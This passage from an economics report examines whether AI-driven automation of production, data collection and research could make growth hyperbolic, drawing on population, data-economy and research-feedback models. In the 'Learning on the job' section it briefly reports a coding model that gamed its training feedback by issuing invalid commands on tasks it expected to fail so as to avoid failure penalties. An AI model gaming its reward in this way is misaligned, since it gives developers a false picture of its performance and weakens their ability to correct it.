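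Unlimited intelligence would not necessarily produce unlimited output. Aghion and colleagues separate productivity at cognitive tasks from productivity at physical ones, and let an AI system improve its own cognitive ability hyperbolically. If physical tasks are essential, output explodes only if the AI can also improve physical productivity without limit. They suggest that a law of nature, such as the thermodynamic limits on power plants, might prevent this. A model in which A becomes infinite therefore implies an economic singularity only if it also connects A to everything that people buy.

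### The doomsday equation

Hyperbolic growth has a long record in one series of data, the number of people alive. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, describes their model as "surprisingly accurate". It has the form dy/dt = c × y^(1+e), with e very close to 1, and the fitted curve is roughly

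population = 179 billion / (years remaining until late 2026)

Von Foerster's population curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. He argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and so grow faster. He didn't expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that he was using the equation to get attention. He wanted people to bring population growth under control.

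The forecast held up well for a while. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, world population was above the forecast. It fell below around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*. By 2016 the equation implied population growth of 9% a year, but actual growth was a little over 1%. At the start of 2026 the equation gave about 200 billion people, when there were just over 8 billion, and the predicted date of 13 November has now passed.

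The curve had matched nearly two thousand years of estimates, and the actual figures had even moved ahead of its predictions. Within three decades of that, it was wrong by a factor of about 25. To understand why it failed, we need to explain why it fitted in the first place.

### From people to ideas to people

The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines two old arguments. The first is that many people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population produces more technology for everyone. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that when people are poor, better technology lets more of them survive, and population rises until incomes fall back to where they started.

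These form a loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas support more people, and the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. In the notation used here, e is 1. Kremer found that the prediction fits most of history. He also compared societies that had no contact and so couldn't have shared technology, and found that those that started with more people had faster technological progress and population growth. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a good fit to one world total, because many mechanisms could produce a single rising curve.

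Trammell and Korinek point out that Kremer's model has the same mathematics as the automation models, with people in place of machines. Both inputs grow when output grows. Kremer's model therefore provides a historical case, which the AI models otherwise lack, where this kind of feedback loop may have run for thousands of years.

David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, extended the idea to total output. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) presents the work for general readers, and Roodman (2026) is the full paper. Roodman fits a model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The model adds randomness to the hyperbolic equation, so wars, plagues and lucky discoveries can push growth off course for a time. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions for them. When he runs the model forward, an explosion in world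 output is "all but inevitable", and the median date is 2047.

Roodman draws two lessons from this rather than presenting it simply as a forecast: theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest. The instability could go in either direction, since a system with strong feedback can also collapse.

### How good are the data?

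Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE or for millennia afterwards, and Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the ancient figures are too unreliable to show that growth was hyperbolic. Growth might have accelerated smoothly for ten thousand years, or it might have jumped a few times, for instance when people took up farming and again when they built factories. Rough estimates would produce a similar hyperbola in both cases. Forecasters could use a smooth hyperbola to date the next acceleration, but a history of separate jumps would show only that jumps are possible.

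*Estimating World GDP* (DeLong 1998) shows how economists construct such figures. DeLong takes population from Kremer and has to work backwards to estimate output per person before 1820. In one version, he assumes that output per person was constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820 and grew at a constant rate elsewhere. In another, he assumes a fixed relationship between population growth and output per person. The two versions give very similar totals, which supports the calculations but not the historical accuracy of the estimates. If an economist infers early incomes from population growth and then fits a model linking the two, part of the good fit comes from the assumption used to infer those incomes.

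The criticism weakens the case for any particular curve more than the case for acceleration. Growth was clearly far slower before 1700 than after 1900, even if the precise figures are uncertain. But the estimate of e depends on the shape of the curve, and the time to infinity depends on e, so poor data make a date like 2047 hard to rely on.

### How falling fertility broke the loop

The other problem for the historical forecast is that people changed their behaviour. In Malthus's world, richer families had more surviving children. During the *demographic transition*, which began in Europe and has since spread to most of the world, families had fewer children as they became richer. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treats this turning point as the moment the singularity was cancelled.

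In the model, this means higher output no longer leads to more people. Research effort then grows only as fast as population and the share of people in research allow, however fast output rises, and technology settles into steady exponential growth. If the number of researchers also stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world growth accelerated over ten thousand years because labour, capital and technology could all expand with output. He attributes the fairly constant growth of output per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years or so to labour no longer expanding with output. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes the same argument against extrapolating Roodman's fitted model, which gives an even chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043. If more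 output no longer produces more people, models in which ideas get harder to find predict no acceleration, and the data since 1880 show none.

That is a strong objection to the date, but it also suggests what could make growth accelerate again. Davidson and Alexander both consider whether AI could replace people in the loop. A richer society may not have more children, but it can build more computers, and if those computers can do research, more output once again means more researchers. We can't learn from the population record whether computers will be able to do research. The record does show that a loop can fit the data for centuries and then fail within a generation, in this case because it depended on how many children people chose to have.

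## Can data from production keep automating production?

As societies grow richer, they no longer have more children, but they still produce more records of how people work. AI developers can use these records to automate more of that work, which increases output and generates more records.

Economists have modelled this loop in two ways. In one model growth eventually stops, and in the other output becomes infinite in finite time. Maryam Farboodi, an economist at MIT, co-wrote both.

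### Data that improves predictions

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, treat data as information that helps firms predict. They first circulated the argument in 2019 as *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*. Every firm in the model has to guess the best way to produce, much as a bakery guesses each morning what its customers will want. A better guess makes the product more valuable, and each sale provides data for the next guess.

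In the simplest version, quality equals some maximum minus the average squared error of the guess. Part of the error shrinks as data accumulate, and the rest is chance. Suppose the maximum is 10, chance lowers the bakery's quality by 1, and what it hasn't yet learned lowers it by another 1, so quality is 8. Doubling the bakery's stock of knowledge raises quality to 8.5, and doubling it again raises quality to 8.75, but quality can never pass 9.

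Growth could continue forever only if a perfect forecast made infinite output possible and today's data were enough to predict the future perfectly. Farboodi and Veldkamp find both conditions implausible. People who knew tomorrow's conditions could produce today what they would otherwise have produced tomorrow, but that is still a finite amount.

The loop can still accelerate a firm's growth for a while. A new firm with little data makes poor products, sells few of them and learns slowly. Once it has enough data, its growth can speed up before levelling off. It may even sell at a loss to collect data, which Farboodi and Veldkamp compare to Amazon's early losses of $2.8 billion. A few years of accelerating growth at a company whose products improve with use are therefore weak evidence that the whole economy will accelerate.

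The one exception they allow is data used for research, where each discovery can build on the last and growth can continue. Prediction error still can't fall below zero, but this limits the size of each improvement rather than the total improvement.

### Data that lets machines do more tasks

In *Data-Driven Automation*, which Farboodi wrote with Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, firms use data to train machines. Production consists of many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one:

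output of a task = L_i + D_i^η × K_i

Here L_i and K_i are the workers and machines assigned to task i, and D_i is the stock of data about that task. One unit of output is what one worker produces in a year. The exponent η, between zero and one, measures how strongly data improves the machines. If η is 0.2, as in the paper's simulations, a 32-fold increase in data doubles the machines' productivity.

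The proof that output becomes infinite assumes that all tasks are alike. Firms then produce the same amount of each, so σ between tasks no longer matters, and the model simplifies to

Y = D^η × K + L

f = D^η × K / Y

dD/dt = Y

dK/dt = sY − δK

The first line is the AK + L economy from the start of this report, with data now determining A. In the second, f is the fraction of tasks that machines do. In the third, every unit of output creates one data record, which never loses its value. The fourth is ordinary saving and depreciation.

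Suppose machines produce 25 units and people produce 75, so f is 25%. If the data grow 32-fold while the number of machines stays the same, machines produce 50, total output is 125 and f rises to 40%.

Data alone can't make this economy explode. With a fixed capital stock and η at 0.2, output eventually grows in proportion to the fourth root of time. An economy that had run the loop for a century would need another 1,500 years to double its output and halve the fraction of tasks that people do. Capital alone isn't enough either, because with a fixed stock of data the economy settles into steady growth at best. Output becomes infinite when both grow, because more machines produce more data, which makes each machine more productive.

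The proof has four main steps:

1. People produce L every year whatever the machines do, so data grow without limit. Machines eventually become productive enough for investment to exceed depreciation, and from then on capital grows.
2. Now ignore everything that people produce. This leaves less output, less data and less investment, so the real economy always stays ahead of the machine-only one. If the machine-only economy reaches infinity, the real one must too.
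3. In the machine-only economy, each unit of output adds one unit of data and s units of capital, before depreciation. Depreciation becomes negligible relative to investment as machines improve, so K eventually stays above some fixed multiple m of D.
4. Data therefore grow at least as fast as dD/dt = m × D^(1+η). This is the hyperbolic equation from the previous section, with e equal to η, so D becomes infinite on a finite date.

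The paper also lets households choose how much to save and shows that they can optimally keep saving a large enough fraction for the result to hold.

Any positive η is enough for output to reach infinity in finite time, but this can take a long time if η is small. Once machines do nearly all the work, output grows in proportion to D^(1+η), so the feedback exponent for output is η/(1+η). If the economy is growing by 2% a year at that point, output reaches infinity 300 years later when η is 0.2 and 150 years later when η is 0.5.

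### The assumption that reverses the result

The models differ mainly in whether data can improve production without limit. Quality has a maximum in the first model, while D^η grows forever in the second.

*Data-Driven Automation* takes its formula from research on how language models improve with more training data. Researchers measure a model's *loss*, meaning how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, and typically find

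loss = floor + B / D^b

where B and b are positive constants, and the model is large enough that its size isn't the constraint. The paper leaves out the floor and assumes that a machine's productivity is one divided by its loss, perhaps raised to some power. It calls this assumption "substantial". If we put the floor back, productivity has a maximum, just as in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model.

But growth wouldn't necessarily stop. If machines can do every task and their productivity levels off at some maximum A, the economy approaches steady growth of sA − δ a year, provided this is positive. Farboodi and Veldkamp get zero growth because capital in their model also has diminishing returns, so firms stop expanding once quality stops improving.

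The paper defends unlimited productivity by pointing out that cheaper capital would drive the cost of automated tasks towards zero anyway. This is a good reason to expect full automation, but it does little to justify expecting infinite output.

Productivity could keep rising even after a language model's loss reaches its floor, because some of what the model fails to predict is arbitrary wording. A system could write flawless contracts without being able to predict each word a lawyer would choose. But once the work is flawless, productivity can rise further only if machines become faster or cheaper, and it is unclear why more records of the same task would keep making them so.

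The models also differ on whether data last. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, data go out of date because firms use them to predict things that change, such as customers' tastes. *Data-Driven Automation* assumes that a system that has learned a task can always do it. This difference matters less, because even if data lost a fixed fraction of their value each year, an economy that started with enough data and machines could still have an explosion, though one would no longer be guaranteed.

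### Can machines learn the last tasks?

*Data-Driven Automation* assumes that data help machines at every task. The paper acknowledges that current systems can't do some tasks however much computing power they have, and that AI companies pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data separately. It suggests that this may be a "cold start" problem, which enough human labelling or workplace recording would solve.

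In a version with a cold start, machines are useless at a task until D^η passes some threshold. With η at 0.2, doubling the threshold requires 32 times as much data. Collecting that data could take a very long time for a rare task, because the economy produces few records of it. Firms may also collect too little data on such tasks, since they ignore the benefit to others.

Data from related tasks could help keep automation going. The paper proves that if every task can learn from every other, even through a chain of intermediate tasks, machines eventually do almost everything. Without these spillovers, automation can stall when σ between tasks is above 1/η, which is 5 in the simulations. Firms then put their machines into the tasks that already have the most data, and the other tasks fall further behind.

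The economy could also keep inventing new tasks. People learn from far fewer examples than machines do, so they would have an advantage at these tasks until enough records accumulated for machines to learn them. And if some essential task can't be learned from data at all, the explosion may never happen, a problem known as weak links.

### How quickly does more data lose value?

No source here estimates η for the whole economy, and the value of 0.2 is only illustrative. Even the inputs are hard to observe. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish what they spend on data, or that researchers could estimate it from data suppliers' sales.

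Experiments on language models show strongly diminishing returns, especially when developers reuse the same text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on a fixed collection of 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). After about three passes, further training on the collection made the models worse at predicting new text.

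More data from users may continue to improve AI systems. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion system at Tencent on what programmers wrote after seeing its suggestions. Performance on a Python test generally kept improving as they increased the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. But this is less than a sevenfold increase, which would raise productivity by less than half if η is 0.2, and the improvement could still level off with more data.

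### Can AI-made data replace records of human work?

The second step of the proof leaves out all human work, so its data come entirely from machines. If only people's work produced useful data, D would grow by L each year instead of by Y. Growth could still speed up as machines improved, but output would stay finite at every date.

Growth would also speed up very slowly. If we ignore depreciation, the growth rate is proportional to D^η when machines do nearly all the work, where D is the stock of data. With η at 0.2, the growth rate doubles only when the stock is 32 times as large. If the initial stock equaled thirty years of human work, that would take 930 years.

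The evidence suggests that AI-made data are useful mostly for getting more out of human data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than a thousand language models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and textbooks an AI had written from scratch gave notably worse results.

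Roberts and colleagues went further by having a model rewrite its own training data. They first trained a rewriter on the 5 billion tokens, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. At every size they tried, the new model beat the best one trained on the originals alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the mixture rose from 13% to 71% as they increased the computing budget eightfold.

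This is good evidence that a model can learn from text written by a model no better than itself. But the rewriter had help from 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten, and the experiment covers only one round. The rewrites also start from human documents, so they can present the facts in those documents more usefully without adding new ones. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which the benefit of synthetic mathematics text levelled off at about 300 billion tokens.

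When each generation of models learns from the last one's output, the models can gradually get worse, which is called *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that this typically happens within a few generations if developers add too little fresh real data. Rare cases disappear first, which is especially bad for automation if the last tasks to automate are unusual.

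Researchers disagree about whether adding synthetic data to real data, instead of replacing it, can prevent collapse. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a finding that it can. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites other researchers who found collapse even with mixed data, or who argued that accumulating data only delays it. Collapse seems most likely when models train on output that nobody has checked, so these results are weaker evidence about systems that learn from the outcomes of their work.

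### Learning on the job

Companies already run a version of the data loop with coding assistants. At Tencent, programmers accepted 25.7% of the system's suggestions before Dong and colleagues began training it on users' corrections, and 35.7% five months later. The improvement carried over to programmers outside the company. Part of the improvement came from better ways of selecting and cleaning the data, so it doesn't measure the return to data alone. The share of code that the AI wrote rose by much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

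Useful records were also much scarcer than records in general. More than 10,000 people used the system each day, averaging 273 requests each, for a total of at least 2.7 million. The main training set contained 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2% of the number of requests in one day. The equation dD/dt = Y treats every unit of output as equally informative, which is far from true here.

The coding company Cursor runs the loop faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say it releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, trained on how users respond to the current one. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. For its separate autocomplete model, Cursor reports 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted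 only about 1% more suggestions for the same amount of work (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer bad ones.

Both companies still depend on people to show the system what good work looks like. Composer also learned to exploit gaps in that feedback. When the developers discarded examples with invalid commands, it began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

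Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between replies from users. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, because users would be judging finished work. If people remain the judges, useful data may grow much more slowly than output, as in the case where only human work counts. Software development can sometimes avoid this because a computer can run and test the code. Jackson and colleagues find the user much harder to simulate than the computer, so the loop will probably need people longest in work where success depends on what somebody wanted.

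## When does automating research make growth explosive?

Firms collect data as a by-product of other work. AI companies also deliberately improve their systems through research, and those systems are doing more and more of that research. Whether this makes growth explode depends on how much extra research effort improves technology, and on how much of the rest of the economy can be automated.

### Production alone or research alone

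Trammell and Korinek compare two hypothetical economies. In one, machines do all the production, including building more machines, but people still do the research. In the other, machines do the research, but production still requires people.

Using machines to build more machines is less like the usual idea of an intelligence explosion, but it raises growth more reliably. The machines multiply even without discoveries, and steady improvements make growth rise from year to year, as in the extreme case of Nordhaus's model.

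Robots might eventually take over production even if they never got cheaper, because wages rise as technology improves. Suppose a robot costs ten times as much as the worker it could replace. If wages rise by 2% a year, the robot becomes competitive after about 116 years. If the robot also gets 10% cheaper each year, it becomes competitive after about 18 years.

In the second economy, workers limit production, so output grows only as fast as technology and population combined. When people do the research, effort grows at the population growth rate n, and technology grows at r × n in the long run. When machines do it, research effort grows with the stock of machines, which grows with output:

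growth of A = r × (growth of A + n)

Solving for the growth of A gives

growth of A = n × r / (1 − r)

With r at a third, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of population growth. If population grows by 1% a year, income per person grows by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. (Rich countries have grown faster than either figure partly because the share of people doing research has risen, which can't continue forever.) If population is constant, long-run growth is zero with or without automation.

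The economy could still become much richer before growth settles at that modest rate. Under the same assumptions, if society devotes ten times as large a share of its machines to research, technology eventually becomes 3.2 times as advanced as it would have been, and a hundredfold increase makes it ten times as advanced. A large increase is possible because information-processing equipment takes up so little of today's spending. Trammell and Korinek add that faster research would also speed up the invention of machines that can do all the production, so the period when only research is automated might be short.

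### Would machines get more out of research than people do?

The estimate of a third comes from research by people, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why r might be higher for machines. A laboratory that wants more human thought has to hire another person, who can communicate only slowly with the others. An AI company can instead build a larger system, which could reduce the losses from crowding and so raise λ. A larger system might also consider bigger combinations of existing ideas than a person can. The difficulty of finding new ideas would then rise more slowly, which would mean a lower β.

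Another reason is that AI companies can copy their best researcher. As more people went into research, their average ability probably fell, so the return to adding researchers looked lower than it would have if their quality had stayed constant. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that r is about 0.6 after correcting for this. With that value, automating research would raise technology growth to 1.5 times population growth, rather than half of it. If r were 0.9, technology would grow nine times as fast as population, and if r were above one, growth would be hyperbolic even though production still needs people.

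On a less optimistic view of research, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so the growth rate of technology could have a ceiling however many researchers there are. Automation would bring the economy to that ceiling sooner, but growth would then be constant. Trammell and Korinek point out that the ceiling might rise as technology improves, for example if better equipment made each experiment faster. Whether growth explodes in this case depends on how fast the ceiling rises, which we know very little about.

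### Automating some of both

Machines are more likely to do only part of the work in both production and research. Aghion and colleagues' condition for hyperbolic growth in such an economy is x/(1−α) > β, where x is capital's exponent in research. Trammell and Korinek give a short derivation that holds population constant.

Output is proportional to A × K^α. If people invest a constant fraction of output, capital eventually becomes roughly proportional to output, so K is proportional to A × K^α. Solving for K gives

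K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α))

Technology grows at rate A^(−β) × K^x. Substituting for K, we get

growth of A is proportional to A^(x/(1−α) − β)

This is the hyperbolic equation from earlier, with x/(1−α) − β as the exponent e, so growth explodes exactly when Aghion and colleagues' condition holds.

When machines do all the research, x equals λ, and the condition simplifies to r > 1 − α. The return to research then has to exceed labour's share of income. If capital's share stays at a third, r must be above two thirds, a weaker condition than the r > 1 required when workers strictly limit production. If r is only a third, capital's share would have to double to two thirds. If r is 0.6, capital's share only has to pass 40%, up from the third that is common today. Both estimates of r are credible, but machines would have to take over much more of production under the lower one.

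### Software, chips and everything else

A single r for the whole economy also hides large differences between fields. In May 2026, Korinek published a model with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden that treats three kinds of technology separately. They are software, S, which determines how much work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power; chip quality, H, which is computing power per dollar; and general technology, A, which covers everything else. Each has its own return to research, rS, rH and rA. (Korinek has since gone to work at the Anthropic Institute, but did this research at the University of Virginia.)

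The three meet in the AI workforce, which is

AI workforce = S × H × spending on chips

Spending on chips is a constant fraction of output, so a richer economy buys more computing power. AI does a fraction f of the tasks that would otherwise need people, and f can differ between sectors: fS in software research, fH in chip research, fA in general research and fY in producing goods and services. The elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is one.

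To see when this economy explodes, suppose the AI workforce grows by 1% and follow what happens:

- Software research effort rises by fS per cent, so software eventually improves by fS × rS per cent.
- Chip quality improves by fH × rH per cent for the same reason.
- General technology improves by fA × rA per cent. Better technology also leads to more investment in ordinary capital, so output rises by fA × rA/(1−α) per cent.
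- AI does more of the work in production, which raises output by another fY per cent once ordinary capital has caught up.

Higher output buys proportionately more chips. Adding up the improvements in software, chip quality and spending gives the next increase in the AI workforce. If it is more than the original 1%, the increase after that is larger still, and growth explodes. The condition is therefore

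fY + fS rS + fH rH + fA rA/(1−α) > 1

The left-hand side is the loop gain that Jones used to explain the simpler condition, now with four routes round the loop. If AI does only general research, only the last term remains, which is Trammell and Korinek's condition divided by β. Davidson and colleagues explain the result as meaning that growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

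### The feedback matrix

The condition above is a special case. In the general model, an economy can have any number of research fields, and progress in one can help research in any other. Davidson and colleagues put these effects into a matrix, a table with a row and column for each field. Each entry is the percentage by which one technology eventually improves when another improves by 1%.

Suppose an economy has only software and chips, and the number of chips is fixed. AI does half of software research, where rS is 1, and 12% of chip research, where rH is 5. A 1% improvement in either technology makes the AI workforce 1% larger, so both columns of the matrix are the same.

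| | If software gets 1% better | If chips get 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Software then improves by | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chips then improve by | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Neither field could produce explosive growth by itself, because a 1% improvement in either one leads to less than 1% of further improvement in the same field. But after a 1% improvement in software, the further gains in both fields together make the AI workforce 1.1% larger. That raises software by 0.55% and chip quality by 0.66%, a total of 1.21%, and the next round adds 1.33%. Each round is larger than the last, so growth in this economy is explosive.

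If AI did only 8% of chip research, the entries in the bottom row would be 0.4% and each round would be 0.9 times as large as the one before. The original 1% would eventually grow to 10% and stop there.

The 1.1 and 0.9 in these examples are the matrix's largest *eigenvalue*, the factor by which each round eventually multiplies an improvement. Growth explodes if it is above one. Here the eigenvalue equals the sum of the two fields' own effects because they share a workforce, but that isn't true of every network. Suppose software helped only chip research, with an effect of 2%, and chips helped only software research, with an effect of 0.6%. Passing through both fields would multiply an improvement by 1.2, so growth would explode even though neither field helps itself directly.

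### How much automation is enough?

Davidson and colleagues use past data on research to put numbers on each term. The loop gain becomes

1 fS + 5 fH + 0.53 fA + fY

We would get the 0.53 for general technology if, for example, rA were 0.32 and labour's share of income were 60%. The table shows the loop gain for various kinds of automation.

| What AI does | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| 5% of tasks in every sector | 0.38 |
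| 13.3% of tasks in every sector | 1.00 |
| 20% of chip research and nothing else | 1.00 |
| All software research and nothing else | 1.00 |
| All general research and nothing else | 0.53 |
| All production and nothing else | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 |

The result for general research agrees with Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research across the economy may not be enough by itself to make growth explosive. The result for production also fits the earlier models, in which automating any research at all takes the economy over the threshold once production is automated.

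The effect of automation rises steeply near that threshold. A 1% improvement eventually adds up to 2% if the loop gain is 0.5, and to 10% if it is 0.9. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating 13% would make growth explosive.

The 13% figure depends heavily on chips, because two thirds of the loop gain from uniform automation comes from the 5 in front of fH. That number reflects how quickly chips have improved compared with the growth in people working on them. Trammell and Korinek warn that this comparison gives the true return only if the chip industry didn't benefit from progress in other industries. If rH were 1, the threshold for uniform automation would be 28%. If software and chips both had the return of a third found for the whole economy, the threshold would be about 46%.

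(In a column for general readers, Davidson and colleagues say that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods. According to their own formula, it is five times. Ten is close to the ratio between chip research and general research.)

The threshold for software alone is even more sensitive to parameter values. If rS is exactly 1, AI has to do every task in software research just to reach the threshold. If rS is 1.25, doing 80% of the tasks is enough, and if it is 0.8, even full automation isn't. But a little automation in other sectors can make up for a large shortfall in rS. With rS at 0.5, full software automation would still produce an explosion if AI also did about 8% of the tasks in each of the other sectors.

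### A singularity in six years?

Davidson and colleagues also simulate the model. When AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite in about six years. If it instead takes over 15% of tasks in every sector, this takes about 16 years, and with 20% it takes about 9. (The text of the May draft has these last two figures the wrong way round, but its chart has them right.)

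Uniform automation of 20% has a loop gain of 1.5, higher than the software case's 1.33, yet its singularity comes three years later, probably because software was already improving much faster than other technologies. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power required to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. The loop gain determines whether growth eventually explodes, but the date also depends on how fast each part of the loop operates. They note that the explosion could take many decades if the loop gain is near the threshold.

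Most economists would find six years startling. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but don't expect it to produce such rapid GDP growth. They point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

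The simulation's six years start on the day AI takes over the tasks, so they aren't a forecast from 2026. The simulated economy goes from no AI automation to the full amount all at once. In practice, companies would introduce AI gradually, and they have already started. Past data on research may therefore reflect some help from AI, which would make human researchers look more productive than they were.

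An overnight switch also gives research a sudden boost, which is much larger in a fully automated field. Suppose AI systems do 100 times as much work as people did on each task they take over, while people do as much as before on the rest. If σ between tasks is one, automating 5% of a field raises its research effort by 26% (100^0.05 ≈ 1.26). Automating 15% doubles it, and automating all of it multiplies it by 100. That large boost probably also helps explain why the software case reaches its singularity so soon.

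The simulation's settings imply investment rates of 41% and 25% of output. Even the lower figure is higher than total investment in the United States, which is usually a little over a fifth of GDP. The investment rate doesn't appear in the explosion condition, because investing a larger constant fraction of output makes the AI workforce larger without changing how strongly it feeds back on itself. But the rate does affect when the explosion happens. If the feedback loop runs only through buying machines, halving the investment rate doubles the wait. Feedback through software is less sensitive to the investment rate, since better software makes existing chips more productive.

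Davidson and colleagues cite data showing that the stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The economy has grown far more slowly, so AI companies must have been taking a rising share of its output, a source of growth that the model's loop leaves out. That share can't rise indefinitely, and once it levels off, spending on chips can grow only as fast as output, as the model assumes.

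### Thirteen per cent of the tasks

The assumption that σ between tasks is one may matter more than any of the numbers. It means that AI can always compensate for a shortage of human work by doing more of its own. In a sector where AI does 13% of the tasks, output can grow tenfold with no extra human work if AI does its tasks about 49 million times as intensively. In the model, this only requires enough chips. But a hospital with AI receptionists wouldn't treat ten times as many patients, however well the receptionists answered the phone.

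If σ between tasks were 0.5, doing the automated 13% infinitely well would raise the sector's output by only 15%. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, and show in an extension that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome them. But the 13% threshold comes from the version without bottlenecks, so it is better read as the amount of automation needed under favourable conditions than as a level that would trigger an explosion.

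Ord makes two criticisms of models like this one. The first is that they may understate what would happen, because the AI systems become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but never more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and argues that AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. The second is that they may overstate what would happen, because their feedback is instantaneous. His theorem about the length of each round therefore applies to this model's infinite output at the end of the six years.

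### Would anyone pay for the research?

In the models so far, research effort depends only on how many researchers the economy can supply. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter emphasise that it also depends on whether anyone wants to pay for it. An invention earns profits only until a better one displaces it, a process Schumpeter called creative destruction. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes how Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt developed this idea. If firms expect future inventions to wipe out their profits quickly, they invest less in inventing today, and in the worst case the economy could fall into a "no-growth trap".

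This is why, as Trammell and Korinek noted, growth doesn't explode in many of these models even when machines do all the research. The pace of innovation can also depend heavily on its cost. Suppose each successful innovation costs $10 million and earns $5 million a year until the next one replaces it. Ignoring interest, firms break even when innovations last two years. More firms enter when innovations last longer than that and some leave when they don't last as long, so the economy gets about one innovation every two years. If AI cuts the cost to $1 million, firms can break even in about two and a half months, and innovations can arrive ten times as often.

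So shorter monopolies don't prevent faster growth if research gets cheaper too. The objection is strongest when part of the cost doesn't fall. If $5 million of the original $10 million pays for human work that AI can't do, innovations have to last at least a year, and the pace can at most double however cheap the rest becomes. In many Schumpeterian models, growth stays constant because the cost of innovating also rises with the profits from it.

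Competition could change what firms research as well as how much. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that invent by combining existing ideas. Combining two very different ideas fails more often but produces a bigger advance when it works. AI helps with every combination, and most with the difficult ones, so firms can at first become more ambitious. But as AI takes over more of the research, rivals also innovate faster, and beyond some point firms may switch to small improvements because a big one wouldn't stay ahead long enough to justify the risk.

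Growth can still rise after that point. Two 10% improvements in a year compound to 21%, which is more than a single 15% improvement. In other cases that Bazzichi and colleagues consider, the improvements shrink so quickly that growth rises and then falls. Like Davidson and colleagues, they assume that σ between research tasks is one, so the slowdown in their model comes entirely from firms' incentives and not from bottlenecks.

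### Why hasn't growth accelerated already?

The Schumpeterian view is partly an attempt to explain why the growth rate of rich economies hasn't risen over the last century, even though the number of researchers has grown enormously. Under the idea production function, the explanation is that new ideas are getting harder to find. If so, automating research speeds up growth, at least for a while.

In many Schumpeterian models, the explanation for the same facts is that research gets spread over more and more products. If an economy has ten times as many researchers but also ten times as many products, each product improves as fast as before. Millions of AI researchers might then mostly give us a wider choice of products, without making any of them improve faster.

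The choice between these explanations therefore affects the forecast. Nearly all researchers who model an AI explosion have chosen the first. Trammell, who has used it himself, lists many examples in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, including an earlier version of the model by Davidson and colleagues. Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition might not hold in an economy where new products absorbed the extra research.

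*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) argues that the product-variety explanation has an implausible consequence. If growth is held back because research is spread across too many products, a government could speed up growth by limiting the number of products. Under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to its early modern level would be worth about as much as making everyone a hundred times richer. The models can avoid this conclusion if extra research on each product achieves very little, but the paper argues that the evidence makes this doubtful, and if it were true, the product-variety explanation would hardly be needed.

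This is a good argument against new products as the main reason growth hasn't accelerated. Whether firms would keep investing as their monopolies got shorter is a separate problem. It is less serious when the cost of research doesn't have to be recovered from sales. A government that pays for medical research because it wants the cures, for example, loses nothing if a better cure arrives the following month. An AI company that uses its current model to develop the next one is in between. It can keep building on its own improvements, but it still has to sell the resulting model before a competitor releases a better one.

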